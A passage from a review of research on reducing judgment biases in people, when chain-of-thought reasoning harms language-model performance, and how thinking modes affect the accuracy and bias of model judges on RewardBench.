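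If this is right, warning her about anchoring or offering her a prize for accuracy should not help much, because neither reminds her of cheap cars. Wilson and colleagues found in 1996 that prizes and warnings didn't work, even when people were told which way the number would pull their estimates. Asking her why 40,000 might be too high should work better, because the question is likely to bring cheap cars to mind.

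Mussweiler and colleagues tested this on 60 car mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years' experience. An experimenter drove up in a ten-year-old Opel Kadett with a dent and said he wasn't sure the car was worth repairing. He told some of the experts he thought it should sell for about 2,800 marks, and others about 5,000, and asked whether his figure was too high or too low. He also told half the experts that a friend had called the 2,800 figure too low or the 5,000 figure too high, and asked them for reasons against the figure he had given. He then asked all the experts for their own estimates.

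The experts who gave no arguments valued the car at 3,563 marks on average after hearing the high figure and 2,520 after hearing the low one. This difference of 1,043 marks was nearly half the difference between the figures they heard, although they could inspect the car as they spoke. Among the experts who argued against the figure, the averages were 3,130 and 2,783, a difference of 347 marks, which is two-thirds smaller.

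This result is harder to interpret because the friend disagreed with the experimenter's figure, so the experts may partly have been taking account of a second opinion. Mussweiler and colleagues also worried that a mechanic might be reluctant to criticize a customer's car until the customer invited objections to the price. As evidence that the arguments mattered, they report that experts who gave more arguments against the high figure made lower estimates. But this correlation was weak (r = −.39, p < .07 on a one-sided test) and did not appear for the low figure.

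In a second experiment, the researchers left out the friend and the customer. Thirty-one students estimated the chance that Helmut Kohl would win the next German election and the chance that his opponent Oskar Lafontaine would become a candidate. They first compared each chance with 20 or 80 per cent, which the researchers described as random numbers. Some then listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it wouldn't, and the rest listed none. The table gives their estimates in standard deviations above or below the average.

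| Number seen | No arguments | Arguments that it would happen | Arguments that it wouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.37 | 0.89 | −0.26 |
| 20% | −0.39 | 0.12 | −0.67 |
| Difference | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.41 |

The arguments moved the estimates in the direction they favored, but they didn't reliably change the difference between the two rows. The smaller difference in the last column could easily be due to chance. So arguing seems to leave the anchor's influence in place and add a second one, which offsets the first only if it moves estimates the other way. The mechanics' estimates moved closer together because those who had heard the high figure argued for a lower price and those who had heard the low figure argued for a higher one.

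The second influence can also be too strong. Students who saw 80 per cent and argued that the event wouldn't happen gave lower estimates (−0.26) than students who saw 20 per cent and argued that it would (0.12). Each group had only about ten students, so this reversal may not be real, but nothing in the method ensures that the two influences will be equal. Mussweiler and colleagues also warn that considering the opposite can spoil an accurate judgment if the person corrects for an influence that wasn't there. For example, an examiner who has seen a colleague's mark but hasn't been swayed by it might argue herself out of the right mark.

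### Any plausible alternative

In the experiments with anchors and general-knowledge questions, people argued for a particular side. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) asked whether people have to argue for the opposite side, or whether arguing for any other possibility would be enough.

They started from the finding that explaining how something might happen makes it seem more likely, even when people know it is hypothetical. In their first experiment, students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, each of whom had made two risky choices and two cautious ones, so the information showed no connection between risk-taking and success. Some students had to explain why risk-takers might make better firefighters, some why they might make worse ones, and some why risk-taking might make no difference. Others gave two of these explanations, one after the other,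 and a control group gave none.

The students then rated the connection from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 meaning no connection. The control group averaged 8.24. Students who had explained only a positive connection averaged 10.12, and those who had explained only a negative one averaged 5.87. But the groups that gave two explanations all averaged between 8.24 and 8.93, and none differed significantly from the control group.

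The students don't seem to have averaged their two explanations. If they had, those who explained a negative connection and no connection would have ended up at about 7.0, midway between the two groups that gave only one of those explanations. They averaged 8.24 or 8.46, depending on which explanation came first. They were also as confident as everyone else, so they were probably not choosing the middle of the scale out of confusion. When they justified their ratings, they were just as likely to mention a connection they had not explained as one they had. Hirt and Markman concluded that having to explain a second possibility makes people realise that the question is open and consider other possibilities on their own.

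Their second experiment supports this. Students read about two school football teams, Norwood and Medway, that were about to play each other. Explaining a big win for one team made students favour that team. But students who explained both a big win and a narrow win for the *same* team favoured it much less, although they had never considered that it might lose. On a scale where higher numbers favour Medway, students who explained only a big Medway win averaged 0.40, and those who explained both kinds of Medway win averaged 0.10. The facts that the two groups remembered favoured Medway about equally.

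The students' judgments became more balanced but their memories did not, which is some evidence against the theory that considering the opposite works by bringing neglected evidence to mind. The theory could still be right about anchors, because the facts people can list may not be the ones they use when judging.

Some of the benefit may also have come from a reminder. Before students gave a second explanation, the researchers reminded them that the first one wasn't the only possibility, or that the game had yet to be played. Students who gave only one explanation did maths problems instead and had no such reminder. If the reminder helped, a sentence saying that other answers are possible might provide part of the benefit of a second explanation.

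Considering the opposite helps only if the alternative is believable. In Hirt and Markman's third experiment, the effect depended on how plausible people found the outcome they had to explain. This makes sense, because someone who has to explain how a hopeless team might win may only become more certain that it won't.

Hirt and Markman counted a judgment as free of bias if it matched the control group's. This is a low standard, because the controls thought taking risks helped firefighters, even though the information showed no connection. A second explanation undid the effect of the first and left people with the beliefs they would have had anyway.

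### When alternatives are hard to find

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) found that considering many objections helped less than considering a few in reducing *hindsight bias*, people's tendency to think they could have predicted something once they know how it turned out.

In their second experiment, 79 students read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who didn't know the result gave the eventual winner a 48 per cent chance on average. (Some students read that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had, and it made no difference which.) Students who knew the result estimated what they would have predicted without knowing it, and they averaged 58 per cent, a hindsight bias of 10 points. Students who also knew the result but first listed two ways the war could have gone differently averaged 54 per cent. Those who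 listed ten averaged 68 per cent, a bias of 20 points, twice that of students who listed nothing.

The students with the larger task came up with more alternatives, almost nine on average. But they also found the task much harder, with a typical difficulty rating of 6 out of 7, compared with 3 for students who listed two. Sanna and colleagues think the students took the difficulty as a sign that there weren't many ways the war could have gone differently. In an earlier study by Schwarz and others, people who had to recall 12 occasions when they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to recall 6. The result reversed when people could blame the difficulty on background music.

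How people explain the difficulty of thinking of alternatives seems to matter in hindsight too. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, Sanna and Schwarz (2003) asked people to list either 4 or 12 ways a football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have ended differently. Having to list 12 increased hindsight bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge.

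A difficult search can sometimes be informative. An engineer who spends a week looking for faults in a bridge and finds none should become more confident in it. But when almost anyone would run out of ideas before reaching ten, it is a mistake to treat running out as evidence.

These experiments are better evidence that a long list does harm than that a short one helps, because the students who listed two alternatives did not differ significantly from those who listed none. Each group also had only about 20 students, and most of this evidence on hindsight comes from one research team. In a later review of hindsight bias, Roese and Vohs (2012) still concluded that considering other causal explanations can reduce it.

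Koriat and colleagues got a large improvement from a table that asked for every possible reason, possibly because people didn't have to produce many. The table set no quota, and people wrote only about three reasons per question. Asking for one or two objections, or for as many as the person can find, seems safer than demanding ten.

### Explaining how a policy works

People can also discover the limits of their knowledge by trying to explain something. Someone who supports a carbon tax, for example, might try to describe step by step how it would reduce emissions, get stuck on how companies would respond, and realise that she understands the policy less well than she thought. In 2013, Fernbach and colleagues reported that explaining policies in this way made people's political positions less extreme.

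This result did not hold up in three preregistered replications with 306, 405 and 343 participants, reported in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*. Participants did say they understood the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their positions stayed as extreme as before and they favoured their own political side just as much. For all but one of the main effects, the replications also suggested that any real effect was too small for the original experiments to have been likely to detect.

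Explaining a mechanism differs from considering the opposite because it doesn't have to produce arguments for the other side. The supporter of the carbon tax has found a gap in her knowledge, but she hasn't found a reason to think the tax is a bad idea. She may also support it for reasons that don't depend on the details, such as thinking that polluters should pay.

The same replications confirmed an older finding that people hold a belief more strongly after justifying it. In Koriat and colleagues' study, by contrast, writing a reason for an answer left confidence unchanged. The results may differ because a single reason for a trivia answer adds nothing new, whereas defending a political position can lead people to think of more arguments for it. The supporter of the carbon tax may well end up supporting it more if she has to say why she supports it rather than how it works.

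## Language models on tasks where thinking hurts people

People who analysed their reasons for liking a jam agreed less with expert tasters, and psychologists know of other tasks on which people do worse when they put their thoughts into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, gave language models six of these tasks to see whether a chain of thought would make them do worse too. It usually did on three of the tasks, while on the other three it helped some models, hurt others or made no clear difference.

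Newer models outperform all the ones in the study, so the scores are a poor guide to what models can do today. The experiments still matter because they tested a rule for predicting when reasoning hurts performance.

### Causes that models might share

Liu and colleagues argue that a human failure should carry over to models only if its cause does. They think models share two of the causes. Some things are hard to put into words, such as the exact shape of a face, so a person or model working in words loses information about them. Explaining also encourages people to look for broad, simple rules, which go wrong when there are exceptions. (Reweighting, the likely cause of the jam result, also depends on some qualities being harder to describe than others.)

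Other causes seem specific to people. A person can lose track of a long list of facts, but a model can look back at its prompt. People without training in logic may talk themselves into accepting a contradiction, whereas models are trained on a great deal of formal logic. Words can also interfere with imagining a physical movement, which models have probably never learned to do. When thinking hurts people for reasons like these, the rule predicts that it need not hurt models.

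For each task, the researchers compared direct answers with answers that followed a chain of thought, usually from the same model. In the tasks with letter strings, faces and vehicles, they cut off direct answers after 10 tokens, which left almost no room for written reasoning.

### Letter strings with hidden rules

In artificial grammar experiments, people study strings of letters such as FDXDC and DGUMQR, then say whether new strings follow the same hidden rules. The rules work like a map of one-way streets, each marked with a letter, and a string is valid if it spells a route from the entrance to the exit. People can often recognise valid strings without being able to say how. In a 1993 experiment by Fallshore and Schooler, people who had to put their thoughts into words did worse. The wider evidence is mixed, and only some studies find that telling people to look for the rules makes them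 do worse.

Liu and colleagues generated 100 such grammars. A model saw 15 valid strings from a grammar and had to classify a new string, which was either valid or made by changing one letter of a valid string. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Correct, direct answer | Correct, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
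| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 51.5% |

The models' scores are much closer together with a chain of thought than without one, so GPT-4o's score probably fell the most partly because it started highest. That doesn't explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score didn't fall, since Llama 3.1 70B had the same score without a chain of thought and dropped almost nine points with one.

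In the study, o1-preview, an OpenAI model that always reasons before answering, got 57.7 per cent right on a subset of 440 problems, compared with 94.0 per cent for GPT-4o answering directly. The two models were trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap of 36 points. In a fairer comparison in the paper's appendix, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.0 to 62.5 per cent when it used a chain of thought on what appears to be the same subset.

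In one case, GPT-4o's reasoning led it to reject a valid string, DGBDQC. It wrote that all the examples had seven letters and rejected the string for having six. But the examples included DGUMQR, which has six letters, and FDXDC, which has five. Comparing neighbouring letters would have pointed to the right answer, because the pairs DG, GB, BD, DQ and QC all occur in the examples. GPT-4o may rely on regularities like these when it answers without reasoning.

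GPT-4o made this mistake by writing down a false rule and then applying it. The limits of language had little to do with it, since the length of a string is easy to put into words. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use pairs of letters, its accuracy with a chain of thought rose only to 68.4 per cent, so it may also have made mistakes when applying a good method.

Newer models still have some trouble with letters when they think, though a model that checks letters more carefully might do better. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a set of tests on individual letters, thinking made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes. Thinking can also hurt on tasks that don't involve letters. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) tested models on working out a pattern from examples and applying it to a new case. The models did better when they answered directly than when they used a chain of thought, and the gap grew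 as the number of examples increased.

### Describing a face

Verbal overshadowing, which may have contributed to the jam result, is best known from an experiment by Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990). People watched a video of a bank robbery. Twenty minutes later, some spent five minutes describing the robber's face while others did an unrelated task. Everyone then tried to pick him out from eight similar faces. Of those who had described him, 38 per cent succeeded, compared with 64 per cent of the others.

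This result has held up, though the effect is probably smaller than it first seemed. *Registered replication report* (Alogna, Attaya and Aucoin, 2014) describes two sets of replications that followed a plan published in advance. In the first set, 31 laboratories accidentally used the wrong order, with the description straight after the video and a 20-minute puzzle before the line-up. Describing the robber lowered correct identifications by 4.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2). An original experiment with a similar order had found a drop of 22 points. In the second set, 22 of the laboratories put the puzzle first, so people described the robber just before the line-up. The drop was 16.3 points (12.1 to 20.5), and every laboratory found a drop.

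Changing the order lengthened the wait before the description and removed the wait after it, so it is unclear which change mattered. It is also unclear how much describing the robber damaged people's memories. Among people who failed to pick him, those who had described him were less likely to choose someone else and more likely to say he wasn't there. Describing him may have made them more reluctant to choose anyone. Because the robber was in every line-up, this caution could only lower their accuracy, but it would have helped if the police had arrested the wrong man.

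Liu and colleagues changed the task to matching photographs. A model saw a computer-generated face and had to find the same person among five others, who all fitted the same description in seven respects, such as age group and hair colour. The original face stayed in the prompt, so the model didn't have to remember it. The prompt also told the model to select a match, which left less room for the caution that may have affected people.

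All six models did worse with a chain of thought. GPT-4o fell from 64.0 to 51.2 per cent, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 66.0 to 54.6, Claude 3 Opus from 44.0 to 29.6 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 97.8 to 94.8. The other two, both InternVL2 models, are weak evidence. Even when they answered directly, they scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing, because they often replied that all the images showed the same person.

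If the harm comes from the limits of language, it should shrink when words can tell the faces apart, for example when only one person has red hair. The researchers tried 100 such problems, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61 per cent when it answered directly to 32 per cent when it reasoned first, a bigger drop than on the original problems. They take this as a sign that the harm is general, but it also counts against their explanation. The result is hard to interpret, though, because GPT-4o's direct score was no higher on these supposedly easier problems.

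The trouble may be that models can't always put into words what they have learned from images, more than that language lacks the words. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) trained models to draw invented people from their names. The models drew the right eye colour and hairstyle, but when asked for the same features in words, they usually did little better than guessing, even though features such as blue eyes are easy to name. However, these models had to recall faces from training, while the models in the matching task were given the photographs.

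### Rules with exceptions

In a 2013 experiment by Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, people learned to sort vehicles into two classes. Most vehicles followed a simple rule, but a few were exceptions. People who had to explain why each vehicle belonged to its class learned more slowly and made more errors, because they kept looking for a rule that covered every vehicle.

The models had to learn the classes of ten vehicles. After each answer, the model was told the correct class, and the whole history stayed in its prompt. Whether a vehicle suited a cold or a warm climate predicted its class for eight of the ten. Each vehicle also had its own number plate, so a model that matched plates to classes could get everything right the second time through the list. The researchers counted how many times through the list a model needed before it made no mistakes, up to 15.

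| Model | Average passes, direct answer | Average passes, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4 | 5.5 |

With a chain of thought, GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 80%, which is what the climate rule alone would give. It kept misclassifying the exceptions, although their correct classes were in its prompt. On the first pass, before it had seen any of the plates, it did better with a chain of thought than without one. Looking for a general rule makes sense for new vehicles but works badly once their classes are known.

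The researchers then removed the harm by changing what GPT-4o reasoned about. When they told it to focus on the plate and ignore everything else, it learned the whole list in 11 of 30 trials. When they told it instead to check first whether it had seen the same plate before, it succeeded in 14 of 15. With both instructions, it made no mistakes from the second pass on, as when it answered directly. This is the study's best evidence about what caused the harm, because the model still reasoned in writing but no longer relied on the misleading rule. Considering the opposite also helps people by directing them to something they would otherwise neglect.

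A model judge could have the same problem if its prompt contains graded examples. If the longer answer won in most of them, the judge might reason its way to a rule that longer answers are better and overlook the examples that contradict it.

In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness with games. Models read records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games and had to work out the rules, some ordinary and some invented. Most models identified over 90 per cent of the ordinary rules. On one invented chess rule, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o scored between 55 and 65 per cent, while reasoning models scored below 25 per cent. As in the comparison between o1-preview and GPT-4o, the models differed in more than whether they reasoned. DeepSeek's reasoning model, for instance, was a 32-billion-parameter version,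 far smaller than the ordinary DeepSeek model in the study.

### Contradictions, cups and apartments

The rule predicts that reasoning need not hurt models on the other three tasks. One of them is noticing contradictions, such as between "whenever it rains, the street gets wet" and "it is raining, but the street isn't wet." Khemlani and Johnson-Laird found in 2012 that people became worse at this if they first had to explain how both statements could be true. This resembles Hirt and Markman's finding that explaining how something might happen makes it seem more likely.

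Liu and colleagues built 3,216 problems of this type, half of them contradictory. On sentences from the largest of their three sources, chain of thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2 to 93.9 per cent and Llama 3.1 70B's from 55.6 to 81.6. Both were close to guessing without it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained about two percentage points. But Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73.2 to 68.2 per cent and Claude 3 Opus from 62.7 to 58.8, so chain of thought still hurt some models despite their training in logic.

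Later models do seem to benefit from thinking when they answer logic questions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on 1,037 questions from the admission test for American law schools. Thinking raised each model's accuracy on the logical reasoning questions by almost four points, from an already high score. But the models did not have to defend a contradiction, which seems to be what misled people.

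The cup task comes from a 1999 study by Schwartz and Black. People saw two cups of different shapes, one containing water, and had to say how full the other should be for both to start spilling at the same angle. They were more accurate when they imagined tilting the cups than when they reasoned in words. The models had to choose one of four marked water levels. Reasoning did not significantly change the accuracy of any of the five models, with differences ranging from a gain of two points to a loss of eight.

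This fits the prediction, but the test was too small to be convincing. With 100 problems and scores near 40 per cent, chance could easily produce a difference of ten points. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt the prediction. On a task about volume, thinking lowered the average accuracy of 12 newer models from 29.2 to 20.2 per cent, and eight of the 12 did worse. Judging volume differs from tilting a cup, but thinking hurt these models even though they also lacked a human sense of movement.

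In the apartment task, Dijksterhuis (2004) showed people 48 facts about four apartments, each for four seconds. People who then did a distracting task chose better than people who spent the time thinking. Liu and colleagues suggest that thinking led to worse choices because people could not keep so many facts in mind.

Deliberation probably didn't hurt people's choices at all. *On making the right choice* (Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues, 2023; first appeared in 2015) reports an experiment in which 399 students chose between four cars or apartments. It used the conditions that supporters of the idea that distraction improves choices considered best for showing the effect. The students picked the best option 61.9 per cent of the time after three minutes of word puzzles and 58.2 per cent after deliberating, a difference that was not significant. The researchers calculated that this result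 was about eight times as likely if distraction had no effect as it was if distraction had an effect like the one its supporters had reported.

Nieuwenstein and colleagues then combined 61 published results, including their own. On average, distraction had an advantage of 0.15 standard deviations, but the studies that found a significant advantage tended to be small. This pattern often means that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. Correcting for the missing studies reduced the advantage to 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

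There is no good evidence that thinking hurts people on the apartment task, so the task can't show whether a human weakness carries over to models. It does show that models can use a chain of thought to add up many facts. Each apartment came with 80 facts, which GPT-4o had rated, and the best apartment was the one whose ratings had the highest total. When the best apartment led by a wide margin, a chain of thought raised accuracy from 81 to 95 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 72 to 84 for Claude 3 Opus and from 80 to 87 for GPT-4o. At the two narrower margins, it still helped both Claude models but made GPT-4o very slightly worse. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse with a chain of thought at every margin, because it often failed to give an answer.

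### How well the rule fits

| Task | Proposed cause of the human harm | Prediction for models | Result with a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strings | Patterns are hard to state | Harm | 7 of 8 models worse |
| Faces | Faces are hard to describe | Harm | 6 of 6 worse, 5 of them significantly |
| Vehicles | People overgeneralise a rule | Harm | 3 of 3 slower to learn |
| Contradictions | People lack training in logic | No consistent harm | 3 of 5 better, 2 mostly worse |
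| Cups | Words displace imagined movement | No consistent harm | No clear change in 5 models |
| Apartments | People have small working memories | No consistent harm | 2 of 4 better, 1 mixed, 1 worse because it often gave no answer |

The rule separates the tasks fairly well, but fewer of the results support it than the table suggests. The apartment task doesn't count as a test of the rule, the cup test was small, and two models did worse on the contradiction task. Liu and colleagues also note that adapting the tasks may have removed the harm from thinking. For example, a model that had to store facts in a limited memory might choose apartments badly after deliberating.

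They did show that tasks where thinking hurts people are a good place to look for tasks where it hurts models. They drew 50 results at random from 378 earlier comparisons of chain of thought with direct answers, and repeated this 100,000 times. No draw had as large an average loss from chain of thought as the 50 results from their own tasks. This test somewhat overstates the certainty, because their results came from only six tasks, and different models often make similar mistakes on the same task.

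A simpler rule, which doesn't mention people, would fit almost as well. Reasoning should help when a model can write out a reliable method, such as adding up merits or applying a rule of logic, and hurt when the direct answer depends on information the model fails to write down. The vehicle task supports this rule, since the harm disappeared once the instructions supplied a reliable method.

### Repeating the tests on newer models

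Nobody seems to have repeated the six tasks with the leading models of 2026, and a clean repetition would now be difficult. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off. Even when the researchers told 29 models not to show any working, the models still wrote long answers about a third of the time.

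If a model reasons even when asked to answer directly, comparing the two conditions can hide most of the effect of reasoning. If reasoning lowers a model's accuracy by 20 points, but the model also reasons in 79 per cent of its direct answers, only the other 21 per cent differ between the conditions, so the measured fall is about 0.21 × 20 = 4 points. The 79 per cent comes from Ariel and colleagues, who found that Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off, gave long answers to that share of a set of maths problems. Its gain from a chain of thought was only 2.7 points by the usual comparison, but 16.0 when the researchers began its direct answers for it and stopped them after a few words. The 10-token limit in the 2024 study also kept direct answers short.

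*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) comes closest to a replication, using 100 trick questions that should be easy for people. One asks whether to walk or drive to a rental agency across the street to return a car. Thinking raised GPT-5.4's score from 70.7 to 74.0 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3 to 80.3. But it lowered GPT-5.4's score by 26.7 points on intuitive physics and by 13.3 on negations and exceptions. Each category had only five questions, and the percentages suggest about 15 answers per category, so a loss of 26.7 points would be four answers. The results are consistent with thinking still doing harm on some kinds of question, but they are not good evidence of which kinds.

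### Stereotypes and other word associations

Some psychologists think people learn stereotypes much as they learn artificial grammars, by picking up on what tends to occur together. If so, reasoning might disrupt both. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this with a word-sorting task. For example, a model might have to label each word in a list of career and family words "Ben" or "Julia". Its bias score is the share of career words it gives to Ben, plus the share of family words it gives to Julia, minus 1, so an even split scores 0. If it gives Ben six of seven career words and Julia five of seven family words, the score is 6/7 + 5/7 − 1 = .57.

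| Model family | Average bias, no reasoning | Average bias, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | .41 | .13 |
| Claude | .59 | .18 |
| Gemini | .52 | .49 |
| Llama | .46 | .46 |

Across 15 stereotypes, reasoning greatly reduced the bias of the GPT and Claude models but made no significant difference to Gemini or Llama. The GPT figures compare two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3. The Claude figures are more reliable because they compare the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, with thinking on and off.

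Apsel and Jones then tried words with no connection to social groups. "Cause" is a neutral word, but people mostly use it for bad things, such as damage or illness, while "restore" tends to go with good things, such as peace or health. The models tended to match words like "cause" with bad words and words like "restore" with good ones, and reasoning did not significantly change this in any of the four model families.

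If reasoning generally stopped models from using statistical patterns, it should have weakened these associations too. The statistical-learning account of the letter-string result therefore needs to be narrower. Reasoning may interfere with patterns that a model must pick up from a few examples in its prompt, but not with associations it learned in training. Or it may do harm only when the model writes down a false rule, such as the one about seven letters.

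Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning reduced social bias because developers train models to avoid stereotypes, and reasoning gives this training more influence on the answer. They did not check this by examining the models' written reasoning. Their explanation would account for why "cause" and "restore" were unaffected, since developers are unlikely to have trained models to treat those words evenly. It would also mean that reasoning can't be relied on to remove a bias that developers haven't targeted. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning ones on cognitive biases. The reasoning model was not less biased in any of the four model families, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce any model's bias.

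## Model judges with and without reasoning

The experiments with letter strings and vehicles suggested that reasoning helps when a model can write out a reliable method. If so, reasoning should help a model judge to check a proof, but it might do little to help it compare two poems. The cleanest test is to run the same judge with its thinking mode on and off.

### The same judge in two modes

Jayarao and colleagues did this with RewardBench, whose pairs of answers fall into four categories. Chat contains ordinary requests. Chat Hard contains pairs whose difference is easy to miss, for instance because the worse answer has the better style. In Safety, the better answer refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one. Reasoning covers mathematics and programming.

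RewardBench normally puts the better answer first or second at random, but the researchers showed the judge every pair in both orders and counted both verdicts. The three Qwen 3 models are tiny by current standards, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

| Category | 0.6B, no thinking | 0.6B, thinking | 1.7B, no thinking | 1.7B, thinking | 4B, no thinking | 4B, thinking |
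|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0% | 83.0% | 86.5% | 93.0% | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Chat Hard | 44.5% | 46.6% | 46.6% | 60.1% | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 47.8% | 48.1% | 71.6% | 71.7% | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 51.5% | 70.3% | 65.8% | 86.9% | 77.1% | 96.1% |

Thinking raised each model's average over the four categories by just over ten points, but the gains varied by category. The 4B model gained about 19 points each on Chat Hard and Reasoning but only 3.5 on Safety, where the two smaller models gained almost nothing. On a sample from a multilingual version of the benchmark, thinking raised the 4B model's average in all 23 language versions, but its accuracy on ordinary chat stayed at about 94 per cent.

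Thinking also made some correct verdicts wrong. On 22.5 per cent of Chat Hard items, the 4B judge was right only with thinking, and on 4.0 per cent it was right only without it. On Safety, the figures were 6.2 and 2.7 per cent. Some of these changes are probably luck, because the model's output is partly random and a second run might give a different verdict. Still, the ratio of corrected to spoiled verdicts is much lower on Safety than on Chat Hard.

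The smallest model scored below the chance level of 50 per cent on Chat Hard and Safety, both with and without thinking. Jayarao and colleagues conclude that a model needs a certain capacity before it can judge reliably. Formatting failures may explain part of the shortfall. With thinking on, the model failed to give its verdict in the required format on 7.0 per cent of Chat Hard items and 4.3 per cent of Safety items. If the researchers counted these as wrong, about half of its readable verdicts were right in both categories, so it was guessing rather than being systematically misled. The model was also large enough to benefit from thinking on Reasoning, where its score rose by 19 points.

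Each comparison uses the same model and prompt in both modes, so differences in size or training data can't explain the gains. The sampling settings differed slightly between the modes, but this probably matters little. The gains may not come from giving reasons as such, however. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning Is Not Free* that developers typically teach open models to reason using problems with checkable answers, and don't train them specifically to judge. In thinking mode, the judge is therefore applying a trained problem-solving skill to other models' solutions. A model without such training that was merely told to explain its verdict might gain much less.

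### Six tests of bias

Jayarao and colleagues tested the 4B judge for bias on 1,000 RewardBench examples. In each test, they changed something that shouldn't affect the judge's decisions and measured its consistency.

| Change | All categories, no thinking | All categories, thinking | Chat Hard, no thinking | Chat Hard, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two answers | 83.4% | 91.3% | 72.8% | 80.0% |
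| Say that 90 per cent of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% | 79.2% | 84.4% |
| Name an author (Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert) | 91.2% | 93.2% | 85.7% | 83.7% |
| Give an assistant's gender, race or health status | 87.8% | 93.2% | 79.3% | 87.9% |
| Add an irrelevant sentence about volunteering | 89.2% | 93.8% | 84.1% | 89.1% |
| Lengthen the worse answer | 73.9% | 83.5% | 59.5% | 71.9% |

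(The last test covers only Chat Hard and Reasoning, where the researchers could verify which answer was better.)

Thinking raised average consistency on every test, though added length remained the hardest change to resist. Much of the gain came from the Reasoning category. When the researchers swapped the answers, consistency rose from 76.4 to 96.4 per cent on Reasoning but didn't change on Chat. In the test with named authors, all of the improvement came from Reasoning, and the average over the other three categories fell from 92.8 to 92.1 per cent, with small drops on Chat and Chat Hard. Jayarao and colleagues write that thinking improved consistency on Chat Hard by 5 to 12 points depending on the bias, which overlooks the drop in the named-author test.

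A judge that has worked out that an answer is wrong does not need clues about who wrote it. Much of the gain in consistency may therefore result from the gain in accuracy rather than from a separate resistance to bias. This would explain why the gain in consistency was largest in mathematics and programming.

An author's name might also be harder to ignore than a story about an animal shelter. If a judge can't tell which answer is better, it would normally be sensible to prefer one written by a human expert. In the test, the name is unrelated to quality because the researchers insert it, but the judge has no way to detect this. The same reasoning could apply to the claim about 90 per cent of people, though, and thinking made the judge more resistant to that claim. The drop for named authors on Chat Hard was only two points, so it may need no explanation.

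### Consistent and wrong

The swap test and the accuracy scores together give a rough estimate of how many verdicts were consistent but wrong. When a verdict changes with the order of the answers, the judge is right once and wrong once, so the pair counts as half correct. Without thinking, the 4B judge changed its verdict on 27.2 per cent of Chat Hard pairs, which adds 13.6 points to its accuracy. Its accuracy was 60.1 per cent, so it must have been right in both orders on 46.5 per cent of pairs. That leaves 26.3 per cent on which it preferred the worse answer both times.

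| | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Changes with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat Hard, no thinking | 46.5% | 26.3% | 27.2% |
| Chat Hard, thinking | 68.8% | 11.2% | 20.0% |
| Reasoning, no thinking | 65.3% | 11.2% | 23.6% |
| Reasoning, thinking | 94.3% | 2.1% | 3.6% |

These figures assume that the 1,000 examples in the bias tests resemble the whole benchmark. If they do, thinking helped in different ways in the two categories. In mathematics and programming, most of the improvement came from pairs where the judge's verdict had depended on the order of the answers. On Chat Hard, position bias fell less, and the larger change was that the judge less often preferred the worse answer in both orders. A swap test would have missed that change because those wrong verdicts were consistent.

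Consistency is just as ambiguous in the length test. The researchers lengthen only the worse answer, so a judge that originally preferred it will probably still prefer it and pass the test. A judge biased toward longer answers fails only on pairs it had judged correctly before the lengthening.

Jayarao and colleagues also tested only some of the known biases in model judges. They built on a catalogue called CALM, which *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) applies to a newer set of judges. The catalogue includes fallacy oversight, in which the judge looks only at the final result and ignores logical errors in the steps leading to it. Thinking would presumably help with this more than with most biases, because it gives the judge room to check each step. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured 12 biases and found that strong judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were still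 highly susceptible to several of them, but that result doesn't compare the same judge with and without thinking.

### Which judgments benefit

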